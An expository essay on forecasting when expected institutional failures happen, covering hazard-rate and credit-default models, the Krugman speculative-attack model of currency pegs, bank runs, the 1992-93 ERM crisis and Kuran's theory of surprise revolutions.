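# Forecasting when an expected institutional collapse will happen

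## Whether an institution will fail, and when

Governments sometimes miss debt payments, cities file for bankruptcy, banks close, and central banks stop defending fixed exchange rates long after informed observers first expected them to. Economists have modeled such events for more than half a century and can often identify which institutions are weak, but predicting when those institutions will fail has proved much harder.

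The usual quotation on the subject comes from Rudiger Dornbusch, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an interview about the Mexican peso for American public television, Frontline's *Dr. Rudi Dornbusch*, he said that a crisis "takes a much longer time coming than you think" and then happens much faster than expected. He said Mexico's crisis "took forever and then it took a night." The interview accompanied a documentary broadcast on 8 April 1997, according to Democracy Now!'s *Former Mexican President Salinas Scandal*. Dornbusch (2002) repeated the point in *A Primer on Emerging-Market Crises* and added that there is "no hard and fast rule about the timing of crises."

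His own record on Mexico fits the remark. In 1993 he showed President Carlos Salinas diagrams of how a strong currency had ended in Chile, and he came away believing that Salinas would devalue after the summer. Salinas did not, and the peso collapsed in December 1994 under his successor. Belejack (1995) reported in *Mexican Soap Opera* that Dornbusch had by then become known in Mexico as the man who spent three years calling the currency seriously overvalued. Investors who ignored him in the meantime were "being paid well to be there," he told Frontline.

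Dornbusch gave numerical criteria for which countries were vulnerable. A country enters what he called the red zone when its currency gains 25% or more in real terms over two or three years and its current account deficit rises above 4% of national income with no correction in prospect. He offered only tendencies on timing. Crises tend to come after elections, because creditors believe that a government facing voters will do anything to delay one; he cited Mexico, Brazil, Korea and Russia. Small events can also set off large collapses. Turkey had "forever been on the short list" until the Romanian subsidiary of a bad Turkish bank failed in late 2000, and within days the currency was close to collapse. The election rule helps a little, since it identifies some months as safer than others, but it rests on a handful of cases that he picked afterwards.

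### What counts as failure

To say that a collapse will happen leaves several questions open. One can ask whether a particular institution will ever fail, which of several weak institutions will fail, or on what date, and a forecaster may know the answer to one and not to the others. Suppose that each of a hundred banks has an 18% chance of failing within a year. If the failures are independent, the total will fall between about 11 and 26 in nineteen years out of twenty, and a deposit insurer can set money aside for that without knowing a single name. (If one failure tends to bring on another, the range is a good deal wider.)

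The answers also depend on the definition of failure. Mexico stopped defending its exchange rate in December 1994 but, with a large loan package from the United States and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), kept paying its dollar-linked debt. A forecast that Mexico would fail was therefore correct if failure meant devaluation, but not if it meant default. The definition matters for companies too. Katz and Shokhirev (2010), in *Default Risk Modeling Beyond the First-Passage Approximation*, point out that many distressed firms renegotiate their debts and carry on, and that governments sometimes step in. Hillairet and Jiao (2010), in *Information Asymmetry in Pricing of Credit Derivatives*, mention the opposite case, "technical default", in which a firm goes bankrupt while it could still repay its debts.

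People can check a forecast only if it specifies in advance whether failure means missing a payment, restructuring debt, filing for bankruptcy, closing or losing power. The failure date is the day that event happens. A deadline forecast gives the probability that the failure happens on or before a stated date.

People who bet through financial contracts have to make this choice. A credit default swap is in effect insurance on a bond. Duffie and Lando (2001) explain in *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* that the buyer pays a regular premium until the borrower defaults or the contract expires, whichever comes first, and on default receives the difference between the bond's face value and what holders can still recover. If the default comes a day after expiry, the buyer receives nothing. A short position has no such expiry. The investor typically borrows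 a security, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less, but the position costs money for as long as it stays open, and that cost can wipe out the gain from being right.

### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that the institution has survived so far. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that it has not failed by time t. Katz and Shokhirev give the standard relation between them as dS/dt = −h(t)S(t), with S(0) = 1. This means the probability of survival falls at a rate equal to the hazard rate multiplied by the current probability of survival. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the solution is S(t) = e^(−ht).

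An institution with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year has a 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, chance of failing within one year. The chance rises to 63% within five years, 86% within ten and 98% within twenty. The median failure date is three and a half years away. An interval that leaves a 10% chance of an earlier failure and a 10% chance of a later one runs from about six months to eleven and a half years. The shortest interval that holds 80% of the probability runs from today to eight years from now, which is hardly more useful for planning.

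The range of possible failure dates is this wide even though the forecaster in the example knows the hazard rate exactly and is certain that the institution will eventually fail. The correct probability of failure within the next twelve months is still below one in five, and a five-year default insurance contract would expire unused 37% of the time.

Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of failure in a given year also does not depend on how long the institution has already survived. If it is still standing after five years, its chance of failing in the sixth is again 18%.

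### What a missed deadline should teach

Forecasters are rarely certain that an institution is doomed. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability at 70%, with the same hazard rate of 0.2 if the institution is doomed and no chance of failure if it is sound. A doomed institution has a 37% chance of surviving five years, and a sound one is certain to. If the institution survives that long, the probability that it is doomed falls to 0.7 × 0.37 / (0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3), or about 46%.

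| Quiet years so far | Probability that it is doomed | Chance of failure in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 13% |
| 1 | 66% | 12% |
| 5 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 24% | 4% |

The chance of failure in the next year decreases from the top of the table to the bottom, although nothing has happened to the institution, because the longer it survives, the more likely it is to have been sound all along. For this reason, some statistical models of bank failure estimate the likelihood of failure separately from its timing.

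One year without a collapse should lower the probability only from 70% to 66%, so it doesn't refute the forecast. A forecaster who still says 70% after ten such years has ignored a great deal of evidence.

How much a forecaster should lower the probability of failure after a missed date depends on how soon they expected the failure. Suppose a forecaster also begins at 70%, but puts 50% on a quick failure, with a hazard rate of 3 a year (a 95% chance within twelve months), and 20% on a slow one, with a hazard rate of 0.2. After a year without a failure, the probability of the quick version falls to 5% and that of the slow version rises to about 34%, so the total probability of failure drops from 70% to 39%. The miss is strong evidence against the stated timetable and, because so much of this forecaster's case rested on that timetable, fairly strong evidence against the whole prediction. It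 would therefore be a mistake to move the date back a year and keep the 70%.

These calculations assume that each hazard rate is constant, but it may change over time. In *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information*, Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues (2004) study a firm whose investors know only whether its cash balance is negative and how long it has been so. Once this distress has lasted past a certain threshold, the model's hazard rate equals one divided by twice the number of years in distress. A firm one year into distress has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and a 29% chance of failing in the next twelve months. After four years, the rate is 0.125 and the chance is 11%. The rate falls because long survival in distress suggests that the firm is recovering.

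Dornbusch held nearly the reverse about countries. The longer a government postpones a crisis, the worse its balance sheet becomes and the larger the eventual damage. Mexico, for example, put off devaluation by moving its debt into short-term, dollar-linked bonds, and the fall of the peso then did far more harm to its balance sheet. The two positions differ over what the fundamentals, i.e. the institution's underlying reserves, losses, debt and income, are doing in the meantime. The firm's cash balance in the model wanders with no trend, whereas Dornbusch had in mind a condition that gets steadily worse behind a screen of new borrowing. A forecaster whose deadline has passed needs to find out why. If a lender of last resort (an official body able to lend to a failing institution) stepped in, the miss is evidence about that lender's willingness to pay and says little about the borrower's health.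 In Argentina in late 2000, Dornbusch wrote, a massive IMF loan postponed a fiscal crisis "until further notice." (Argentina defaulted in December 2001, a month before his paper appeared in print.)

### A barrier and a random arrival

In a structural model, one of the two standard kinds of default model, the value of a firm's assets fluctuates and the firm defaults when that value falls to a barrier, such as the level of its debts. Robert Merton's original 1974 version allowed default only on the day the debt fell due. Fischer Black and John Cox then allowed it at any time, on first contact with the barrier. Katz and Shokhirev show that if assets tend to drift down towards the barrier, default is eventually certain. If they drift upwards, some firms never default. For example, a firm with assets 30% above its debts, trend growth of 4% a year in the logarithm of its assets and volatility of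 20% has a 59% chance of ever touching the barrier. Katz and Shokhirev also let firms survive the contact, through renegotiation or a rescue, which lowers the proportion that ever default.

In such a model, if assets move without sudden jumps, their value must come close to the barrier before reaching it, so an observer who can see both the assets and the barrier gets a warning. The warning may be short for a firm whose assets fluctuate a lot, and a year ahead even this observer can give only a probability of failure.

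The other type, the reduced-form model, leaves out the cause of default. Default occurs at random and without warning, at a hazard rate that analysts usually estimate from the prices of bonds and credit default swaps. Elizalde (2006) observes in *Credit Risk Models III*, a survey of both approaches, that this makes the model easy to fit but removes any link to the firm's finances.

The two accounts of default can describe the same firm, as seen by two people with different information. Dong and Zheng (2014), in *Intensity Process for a Pure Jump Lévy Structural Model with Incomplete Information*, assume that investors can see the assets but not the barrier, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and today's asset value. In the simplest case of their formula, assets start at 100 and shrink smoothly at a rate of 0.2 a year. After one year they stand at 82, and the firm has failed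 if the barrier lay between 82 and 100, which has a probability of 18%. If the firm has survived, investors know only that the barrier lies below 82. During the second year assets shrink to 67, and the chance of reaching the barrier is again 18%.

The hazard rate is a constant 0.2, as in the worked example, and the survival function is the same, although nothing random happens to the firm. A manager who knows that the barrier is at 50 knows the failure date three and a half years ahead. Investors with the same asset figures can give only an interval from six months to eleven and a half years. The even spread of the barrier is an assumption that simplifies the mathematics. If investors had reason to think that the barrier lay near 50, the hazard rate would rise as assets approached that level. In the general version of the model, the hazard rate is highest when assets are at their lowest point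 so far and drops when they recover, because the firm has already survived at every level down to that low.

Uncertainty about a firm's assets has a similar effect. Duffie and Lando suppose that investors know the barrier but receive only noisy accounts. Their example is a firm that closes when its assets fall to 78 and whose last two annual reports both put them at 86.3. The chance of default within a year is about 2.9% if the accounts are exact, and about 6.7% if the latest report has a 10% error. The difference is starkest over very short periods. With exact accounts, default tomorrow is practically impossible, but with noisy accounts there is some chance that the firm is already at the barrier. Duffie and Lando had no evidence on the size of accounting errors, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the bond market gives their mechanism some support. Lenders demand extra interest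 from risky firms even on debt that is about to fall due, which they would have no reason to do if they could see default coming. MSCI's *Forecasting Default in the Face of Uncertainty* (2004) compared three models and found that only the one with a hidden barrier reproduced this.

The conversion does not always produce a hazard rate in the ordinary sense. Elizalde notes that there is none when investors can follow every continuous fluctuation in the assets and only the barrier is hidden. Default still comes as a surprise, but it can happen only at the instants when assets touch a new low. Investors can still work out the probability of default by a given date.

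A hazard rate of this kind depends partly on the observer's information. In *Credit Risk, Market Sentiment and Randomly-Timed Default*, Brody, Hughston and Macrina (2010) model bond prices that rise and fall with the information reaching investors, even when the borrower's condition has not changed. The price of default insurance may therefore jump because of news, accurate or not, even if the borrower's condition has not deteriorated.

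In Hillairet and Jiao's model, managers choose the barrier at the outset and know it exactly, while investors learn only that the firm has not hit it yet. A forecaster who wants a date would then have reason to look for an insider. *Credit risk with asymmetric information and a switching default threshold* (2019) lets managers move the barrier over time, so a low that the firm survived last year no longer proves that it would survive the same low today. Even an insider who knows the present barrier may therefore be wrong about the date, because it depends on a decision that the managers have yet to make.

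## Calculating the collapse of a currency peg, 1978 to 1991

A currency peg comes closer than most institutions to having a failure date that an outsider can calculate. The central bank promises to exchange its currency for a foreign one at a fixed rate, and it can keep that promise only while it has foreign reserves to sell. The first models of currency crises showed that a peg fails sooner than you would get by dividing its reserves by the amount it loses each year, even when both figures are right. If the bank has reserves of 20 billion dollars and loses 4 billion a year, they would last five years at that rate, but people who hold the currency can do the same division and will try to exchange it before the reserves run out.

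### Official gold stocks

The reasoning began with gold. From 1961 the London Gold Pool, a group of eight central banks, held the market price at $35 an ounce by trading from their own stocks. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) describes how the Pool lost gold faster after Britain devalued the pound in November 1967, until a run in March 1968 forced the members to dissolve it. Governments still owned about 25 times as much gold as the world's mines had produced in their best year, and private owners had to guess whether and when governments would sell some of it.

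In *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, Salant and Henderson (1978), two economists at the Federal Reserve, worked out how those guesses should affect the price. They assumed that owners saw the same chance of a government auction in every period, in other words, a constant hazard rate. An auction would lower the price, so owners would keep their gold only if the price rose faster than the interest rate while there was no auction. Suppose gold stands at $100, the interest rate is 2% and there is a 10% chance that an auction next year will leave the price at $70. The price must then reach about $105.60 if there is no auction, or owners would do better to sell now. The actual price rose in long surges of this kind between 1968 and 1974. It fell sharply in August 1972 and July 1973, when newspapers reported that officials were considering sales. No sales followed,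 and the price later rose above its previous peak.

The date of an auction is random in this model because it depends on a decision traders cannot foresee. Salant and Henderson then considered a government that commits to selling at a fixed price until its stock runs out. In that case, they could calculate when the policy would end.

When a government fixes the price of gold, holding it earns nothing, so private owners sell theirs to the government, which then supplies dentists and industry from a shrinking stock. Private investors will buy the gold back only if they expect its price to rise at the rate of interest until it reaches the level at which users stop buying. Speculators therefore buy the government's entire stock on the day it shrinks to exactly the amount that users would consume as the price rose along that path from the official price. If they bought earlier, they would pay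 more than the gold would be worth without the government's support, and if they waited, they would miss a certain profit.

For example, suppose users buy 100 tonnes a year at any price up to twice the official one and none at higher prices, and the interest rate is 5%. At that rate the price takes about 14 years to double, so the attack comes when about 1,400 tonnes remain. A government that began with 3,000 tonnes could have supplied users for 30 years, but after about 16 years it loses the last 1,400 tonnes at once. Salant and Henderson concluded that then-current proposals to stabilize the prices of certain metals in the same way "seem destined to fail."

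### The shadow exchange rate

According to *Perspectives on the Recent Currency Crisis Literature* (Flood and Marion, 1997), Paul Krugman visited the Federal Reserve soon after Salant and Henderson had drafted their paper and saw that their argument also applied to currencies. In *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979), Krugman set out to explain the "standard" crisis, in which reserves decline gradually until a speculative attack takes the rest, "generally well before" they would otherwise have run out. In 1984, Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler, linear version of his model, which gives the date of the attack in a single line of algebra.

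The central idea is the shadow exchange rate, the rate that would hold if the peg ended now and the central bank had no reserves left. S is the price of foreign currency in domestic money, so a rise in S means a weaker domestic currency. The derivation has four steps.

1. The money supply is the sum of the central bank's reserves, R, and domestic credit, D. The government covers a budget deficit by having the central bank lend to it, so D grows by m a year.
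2. The demand for money is bS − a(dS/dt). People need more money when S is higher, because prices at home rise with it, and they hold less when they expect the currency to lose value.
3. While the peg holds, S is fixed and the demand for money does not change. People exchange the unwanted new money for foreign currency, so reserves fall by m a year.
4. After the peg ends, the money supply is D alone. The currency then weakens steadily, with S rising by m/b a year, and the equation bS − a(dS/dt) = D gives a shadow rate of D/b + am/b². (The equation has other solutions, in which the currency falls ever faster only because people expect it to, and the model leaves these out.)

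The attack comes when the shadow rate reaches the pegged rate. At the peg, b times S equals today's R + D. After T years credit has grown to D + mT, so the two rates are equal when D + mT + am/b = R + D. This gives

T = R/m − a/b.

With R = 20 billion, m = 4 billion and a/b = 1.5 years, the peg collapses after three and a half years. The central bank then loses its remaining 6 billion at once. This sum equals am/b, the amount of money that people no longer want to hold once they expect the currency to lose value every year.

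The table shows what speculators would gain or lose by attacking at other times, assuming a money supply of 60 billion and a peg of one unit of domestic money per dollar.

| Year of attack | Reserves left | Shadow rate | Result for those who buy dollars at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 billion | 0.77 | Lose 23% |
| 2 | 12 billion | 0.90 | Lose 10% |
| 3.5 | 6 billion | 1.00 | Break even |
| 4.5 | 2 billion | 1.07 | Gain 7% |

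### Why a certain collapse comes early

If speculators waited until reserves ran out in year five, the price of a dollar would jump by 10% that day. Anyone who bought dollars the day before would make 10% overnight, so everyone would try to, and the reserves would run out a day early. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to three and a half years, because anyone attacking before then would lose money. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, calls this backward induction and states the general result that a crisis occurs "as soon as a speculative attack can succeed."

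The result still allows people to foresee a collapse. Everyone in the model knows from the beginning that the peg will fall after three and a half years. The collapse does not happen sooner because the exchange rate does not jump on that day, so nobody can gain by moving first. The argument does imply that if an attack could bring a peg down today and everyone knew it would fall next year, it would already have fallen.

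A peg's survival is therefore useful evidence for a forecaster. If its end is certain and an attack would succeed now, as critics claim, somebody should already have attacked. Since nobody has, either one of those two claims is false, or investors do not know what the critics know or cannot afford to act on it. Krugman accepts that there is a "crisis zone", a range of reserves in which an attack would work, but he expects a doomed peg to fall as soon as its reserves enter that range. This is hard to check against history. For example, the attack that drove Britain out of Europe's exchange rate system in September 1992 would refute him only if a similar attack would also have worked several months earlier.

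The attack seems unfairly early, because in the worked example the government still has enough reserves for another eighteen months. Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues (1999) note in *Currency Crises* that such a government would feel ready to defend its currency for a long time, and would have done so if speculators had left it alone. Its policies had nevertheless made the peg's eventual collapse inevitable.

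The argument also depends on the promise to exchange the currency at the full official rate until the peg ends. Each holder who sells at that rate reduces the reserves. Bondholders of a nearly bankrupt city, by contrast, can only sell to other investors, at a price that already reflects the danger. Those sales take no cash from the city, so knowing that it will fail does not hasten its failure in the same way.

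### How uncertain the date is

Traders in the linear model know exactly how fast credit will grow, but an outside forecaster may know only that it will grow by between 2 and 6 billion a year. The formula then puts the collapse anywhere from 1.8 to 8.5 years away. The level of reserves that triggers the attack also varies, from 3 billion at the slow rate of credit growth to 9 billion at the fast one. Uncertainty about a/b affects the date much less. If a/b lies between one and two years and credit grows by 4 billion a year, the collapse is between three and four years away.

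Even so, the formula narrows the range of possible dates. If every rate of credit growth between 2 and 6 billion is equally likely, the middle 80% of the dates fall between 2.1 and 6.8 years away. A constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year gives nearly the same median but a range more than twice as wide. The forecaster can also improve the estimate each year by observing how fast credit grows.

Random credit growth limits this improvement. Flood and Garber extended their model to that case, in which the peg ends the first time the shadow rate reaches the pegged rate. Suppose credit grows by 4 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 billion and no jumps. The attack still comes when reserves fall to 6 billion, but even a forecaster who knows every parameter cannot tell exactly when that will be. The median date is about three years away, and the middle 80% of possible dates are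 between 1.6 and 5.9 years away.

| Reserves today | Chance of collapse within a year |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1% |
| 15 billion | 16% |
| 10 billion | 67% |
| 8 billion | 87% |

The figures in the table are much more useful than a constant hazard rate for forecasting whether a peg will collapse by a given date, because they rise steeply as the collapse approaches. A forecaster could say with some confidence that a peg with 20 billion in reserves will last the year and that one with 8 billion will not.

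If credit moves in jumps, as it does when a central bank lends a large sum in one quarter, the shadow rate can jump past the peg. The currency then falls suddenly, and those who have already sold it make a profit they could not have counted on. Before the collapse, investors who stay in the currency want extra interest, roughly equal to the probability of a collapse multiplied by the expected loss. Dornbusch's investors in Mexico were collecting such a premium. The expectation of a collapse also reduces the demand for money, so reserves fall faster than credit growth alone would imply.

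Herminio Blanco and Garber first tested the model empirically in 1986, using Mexico's crises of 1976 and 1981–1982. They made one change to it, having the government devalue before speculators have taken all its reserves, as governments often do to protect what is left. *25.4 Empirical Work*, a section of the *Handbook of Exchange Rates*, reproduces their estimates of the chance of devaluation in the following quarter, which rose as each crisis approached. This is encouraging evidence that the model can give useful probabilities, but two episodes in one country are too few to establish how often the same method would have raised false alarms elsewhere.

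### Governments that can change their minds

In Krugman's model, the central bank sells reserves until none remain, and the government keeps creating money regardless. Krugman and colleagues concede that this treats policy "in a very mechanical way." Real governments can cut their deficits, and central banks can raise interest rates to make the currency more attractive. Governments can also borrow more reserves, as Maurice Obstfeld notes in *The Logic of Currency Crises* (1994). The figure of 20 billion in the formula and the date of the collapse therefore depend partly on policy choices.

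Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, found a further problem after Mexico's peg collapsed in December 1994. The model assumes that the money supply shrinks when speculators buy the reserves. They call this "grossly at odds with actual experience," because central banks usually replace the lost money by lending more at home. Changing this assumption greatly changes the predicted date. If everyone in the worked example expected the central bank to replace the money, the supply would still be 60 billion after an attack and the shadow rate would be 1.10 from the first day. The peg would fall immediately, however large the reserves. Pegs defended in this way have often lasted for years, so Flood and colleagues used a different model of the exchange rate.

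In some cases the limit is how much the central bank is willing to buy, not how much it holds in reserves. In the spring of 1971 Germany's central bank was buying dollars to stop the mark from rising, and it could create as many marks as it liked to pay for them. Goldstein and Neumeyer report that it bought a billion dollars over 3 and 4 May and another billion in the first 40 minutes of trading on 5 May, and then gave up. They explain the episode by extending Krugman's model to a central bank that will hold only so many dollars. Krugman had objected to an earlier attempt by Garber to apply such models to the postwar dollar system, because he thought of them as parables about capital flight in Latin America. Garber replied that an attack requires only some limit on what the authorities will spend to defend the rate. His point explains why an attack can happen but is less help in forecasting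 when, because outsiders can count a central bank's reserves but can only guess how long it will be willing to defend the rate.

Krugman answered the general criticism by arguing that the early attack does not depend on the government behaving mechanically. In his 1996 model, the government weighs the harm from keeping the peg against the damage to its reputation from abandoning it. That harm grows with the gap between the pegged rate and the rate the government would prefer. It also grows with the devaluation investors expect, because they demand higher interest rates to compensate.

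In a simple version of the model, let the government's loss from keeping the peg be (g + x)², where g is the gap in percent and x is the expected devaluation in percent, and let the loss of reputation from abandoning it be 100. If investors expect no devaluation, the government gives up when g passes 10. If they expect a devaluation that closes the whole gap, x equals g and the government gives up when g passes 5. Suppose the gap starts at zero and widens by one percentage point a year. Without an attack, the government would devalue after ten years. Investors who know this will sell in the ninth year, which raises the loss from keeping the peg to 18², or 324, and the government gives up then. Others therefore sell in the eighth year, and the same reasoning moves the attack back to the fifth. Before then, even a full-scale attack would fail.

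Krugman lists several conditions that might worsen predictably in this way, including inflation above that of trading partners, rising debt and an approaching election. The reply preserves the claim that a foreseeable collapse comes early, but it makes the date harder to calculate because the damage to reputation appears in no published accounts. If that damage could be anything from 36 to 196, the attack in the example could come at any time from the third year to the seventh.

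Backward induction also requires that the peg is certain to end and that investors' expectations about the future affect the government now. Krugman acknowledges that one of Obstfeld's models does not meet the second condition, because only past expectations, already built into wages, influence the decision to devalue. The first condition fails whenever a government might still change course. Speculators then have no final date from which to reason backwards, and an attack may succeed because enough of them expect it to. Obstfeld had already explored this possibility in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*.

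## Runs and revolts with no fixed date, 1983 to 2007

A bank, like a currency peg, can collapse because enough people expect it to. Banks take deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years, so even a sound bank cannot repay everybody at once. In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a run, in which many depositors withdraw together because each fears being last.

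### A bank with two possible outcomes

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 and the bank invests the whole $10,000. The investment doubles in two years, but if the bank sells after one year, it only gets its money back. Depositors can take out $110 after one year, or wait and share equally whatever the bank has after two. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows at the start who they will be.

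If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $2,750 and the remaining $7,250 doubles to $14,500. The other 75 depositors get $193 each, so they were right to wait. If all 100 try to withdraw after one year, they claim $11,000, but the bank has only $10,000. The first 90 receive $110, the next receives $100 and the last nine receive nothing. Anyone who waited for the second year would also receive nothing, so it makes sense for every depositor to run. A depositor who can wait does better by waiting if she expects up to 81 others to withdraw, and by running if she expects 82 or more.

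Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, because nobody could do better by acting differently on their own. The model does not determine which one occurs. Diamond and Dybvig accepted that almost anything could set off the run, including an event with no bearing on the bank, as long as depositors expected one another to react to it. The model therefore gives no failure date, and because it assigns no probability to the run, it gives no hazard rate either.

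It does identify the banks that a run could destroy. This one is exposed because it owes $11,000 on demand and could raise only $10,000. If it had promised $100 for early withdrawals, everyone who waited would get $200 whatever the others did, and nobody would have a reason to run. A government guarantee of deposits also removes the reason, as does a rule that the bank stops paying after the first 25 withdrawals. (The bank in the example is sound, whereas most actual runs have struck banks that were already insolvent.)

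### The European currency crisis of 1992–93

Events in Europe led many economists to think that pegs could fail in this way too. From 1979 the members of the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) kept their currencies within narrow bands against one another, with the German mark as the anchor. After reunification in 1990 Germany borrowed heavily to pay for the east, and its central bank kept interest rates high to hold down inflation. The other members had to match those rates to keep their pegs, although their own economies were sliding into recession. In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the treaty that was to lead to a single currency. Speculators drove Britain and Italy out of the ERM in September, and Sweden, which had pegged its currency without being a member, abandoned its peg in November. More attacks followed in 1993.

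The collapse-date formula, which uses reserves and credit growth, was of little use here because Britain was not printing money to cover a deficit and could borrow more reserves. It was unclear how long the government would tolerate high interest rates while unemployment rose. In Maurice Obstfeld's models, the government weighs the cost of defending the peg against the cost of giving it up, and investors who expect a devaluation can bring it about by making the defense more costly.

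In the earlier example based on Krugman's model, the government loses 100 if it abandons the peg and (g + x)² if it keeps it, where g is the gap between the pegged and preferred rates and x is the expected devaluation. With a gap of 7%, the government keeps the peg if investors are calm, because doing so loses 49. It abandons the peg if they expect a 7% devaluation, because keeping it would then lose 196. The same two outcomes are possible for any gap between 5% and 10%. If the gap stays at 7%, the peg may last indefinitely or fall at any time.

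The range of gaps at which an attack could come shrinks if the gap may widen. If the gap is certain to widen steadily, backward induction implies that the attack comes at 5%. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the gap will widen a little further in the next period, Krugman's condition implies that the peg must fall by the time the gap reaches 8%, so an attack may come at any gap between 5% and 8%. Krugman added that a very large trader could narrow the range further. An investor such as George Soros, who bet against the pound, could take a short position as soon as an attack could succeed and then provoke one.

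Timothy Kehoe, in a comment published with Krugman's paper, objected that the backward induction depends on which expectations hurt the government. In Krugman's model, the government suffers only when investors expect a devaluation tomorrow. Kehoe added a cost for investors being wrong about today, as in Obstfeld's models. With equal weights and a reputation cost of 100, the peg can either hold or fall at gaps between 3.3% and 10%. If everybody knows that the currency will fall tomorrow, it must fall today when the gap is above 5%, but it may still survive the day when the gap is between 3.3% and 5%. Knowing that a peg will fall therefore narrows the range of possible dates but does not always determine the exact one.

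Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994), in *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, looked for warning signs in monthly data from 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. They combined changes in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves, all relative to Germany's, into an index of speculative pressure, which let them include attacks that governments had beaten off. They compared the months of exceptional pressure with quiet months well away from any attack.

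Outside the ERM, the results resembled what the older models predict. Attacked countries had higher inflation and weaker trade balances than countries in quiet periods, and their budget deficits and credit growth also differed. Inside the ERM, Eichengreen and colleagues found hardly any differences except in reserves and interest rates, which they had used to define an attack. Money growth and inflation did differ, but they were lower around attacks, whereas the older models imply they should be higher.

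This is evidence against using deficits and credit growth to predict when an ERM attack will happen, but only weak evidence that the attacks were self-fulfilling. Eichengreen and colleagues pointed out that investors might have foreseen a policy change that had not yet appeared in any figures. Most models of self-fulfilling attacks also predict that governments will loosen policy after an attack, and the study found little sign of this. Its variables did not include unemployment, where Krugman found pressure building in 1992. The ERM also had few members and a short history, so the tests could have missed real differences.

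The results also depended on what counted as failure. When Eichengreen and colleagues looked at all official changes of parity in the ERM, whether or not speculators had forced them, they found the expected high inflation, fast credit growth, large deficits and weak trade. Those figures could have helped a forecaster judge which members would devalue, but were little help in judging which ones speculators would attack.

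Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff argued that the attack on the pound in September 1992 would certainly have succeeded in August. If so, Britain had been vulnerable to attack for some time, and the date was arbitrary. Krugman replied that speculators in August did not know how weak the government's resolve was. In Sweden, speculators attacked the krona in September and failed because the central bank raised its marginal interest rate to around 500%. They succeeded in November. Someone who knew only about the November attack might have wrongly concluded that one in September would have worked.

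When investors are unsure of the government's resolve, Krugman's model produces such failed attacks at predictable times. Suppose the reputation cost is equally likely to be 36 or 196, and the gap starts at zero and widens by one percentage point a year. An attack comes in the fourth year. If the cost is 36, the peg falls, and if it is 196, the government holds out until a second attack in the seventh year. An outside forecaster could predict both dates but not which one would end the peg.

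The markets gave almost no warning of the crisis. Interest rates on the weak currencies did not start to rise relative to German rates until the summer of 1992. Obstfeld and Rogoff took this to mean that investors had rightly thought an attack unlikely, and that some minor event had set it off. Krugman answered that investors who knew a currency was open to a self-fulfilling attack should have demanded extra interest for that risk as well. He and several other economists had predicted the breakup well in advance, and he suspected that the markets had been shortsighted. He admitted that such shortsightedness would damage both theories, since backward induction and self-fulfilling attacks both require investors who look ahead.

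### Citizens who hide their opinions

Bank depositors and currency traders at least know that the others broadly want to avoid losses. People under a dictatorship may not know what others want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, written before that year's revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran (1989) distinguished between the political opinions people hold privately and those they express publicly. People who say what they think keep their integrity, but they may suffer for it if few others publicly agree. Each person chooses a side by weighing integrity against that risk, and ignores their own effect on the outcome because one person's influence is tiny.

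For example, suppose the social reward for backing either side equals the share of the public already on that side, and complete honesty is worth another 0.8. Someone who privately detests the government will join the opposition once they expect 10% of the public to be in it. Someone with no preference will join at 50%, and a sincere supporter of the government at 90%. These percentages are the people's thresholds, and they fall if the regime becomes less able to punish its opponents.

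The table shows a country of ten citizens, with the number of people who must already be protesting before each will join.

| Citizen | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold after B changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At first A protests alone. B and C would each join if two people were protesting, but only one is. Then something, perhaps an argument with an official, lowers B's threshold from two to one. B joins A, and two protesters are enough for C. Three are enough for D, and so on until all ten are in the street. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

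An observer would have found this very hard to predict, because B stayed silent in public until the day of the protest and would have looked the same with a threshold of one or two. Even a secret police force that knew the other nine thresholds exactly could have gotten the forecast wrong. B may not have known this threshold either, having never faced the choice.

Afterwards the revolt looks inevitable, because ten people now describe grievances they used to hide. Those who joined last also have a reason to exaggerate how long they had opposed the government, because opposition is now socially rewarded. Kuran argued that historians then treat these conflicts as if they had been visible all along and overestimate what anyone could have known at the time.

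He gave three examples of revolutions that came as a surprise. In France in 1789, Louis XVI regarded the middle class as his strongest support. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks. In a study from September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

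After communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to them. It argued that because people hid their dislike of these governments, the governments looked invincible even to those who disliked them. The Berlin Wall opened on the night of 9 November 1989. The Soviet leadership met that day but did not discuss Germany, according to The New York Review of Books. It heard a report from Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov on preparations for secession in the Baltic states. "I smell an overall collapse," he said. He was right about the Soviet Union, which broke up two years later.

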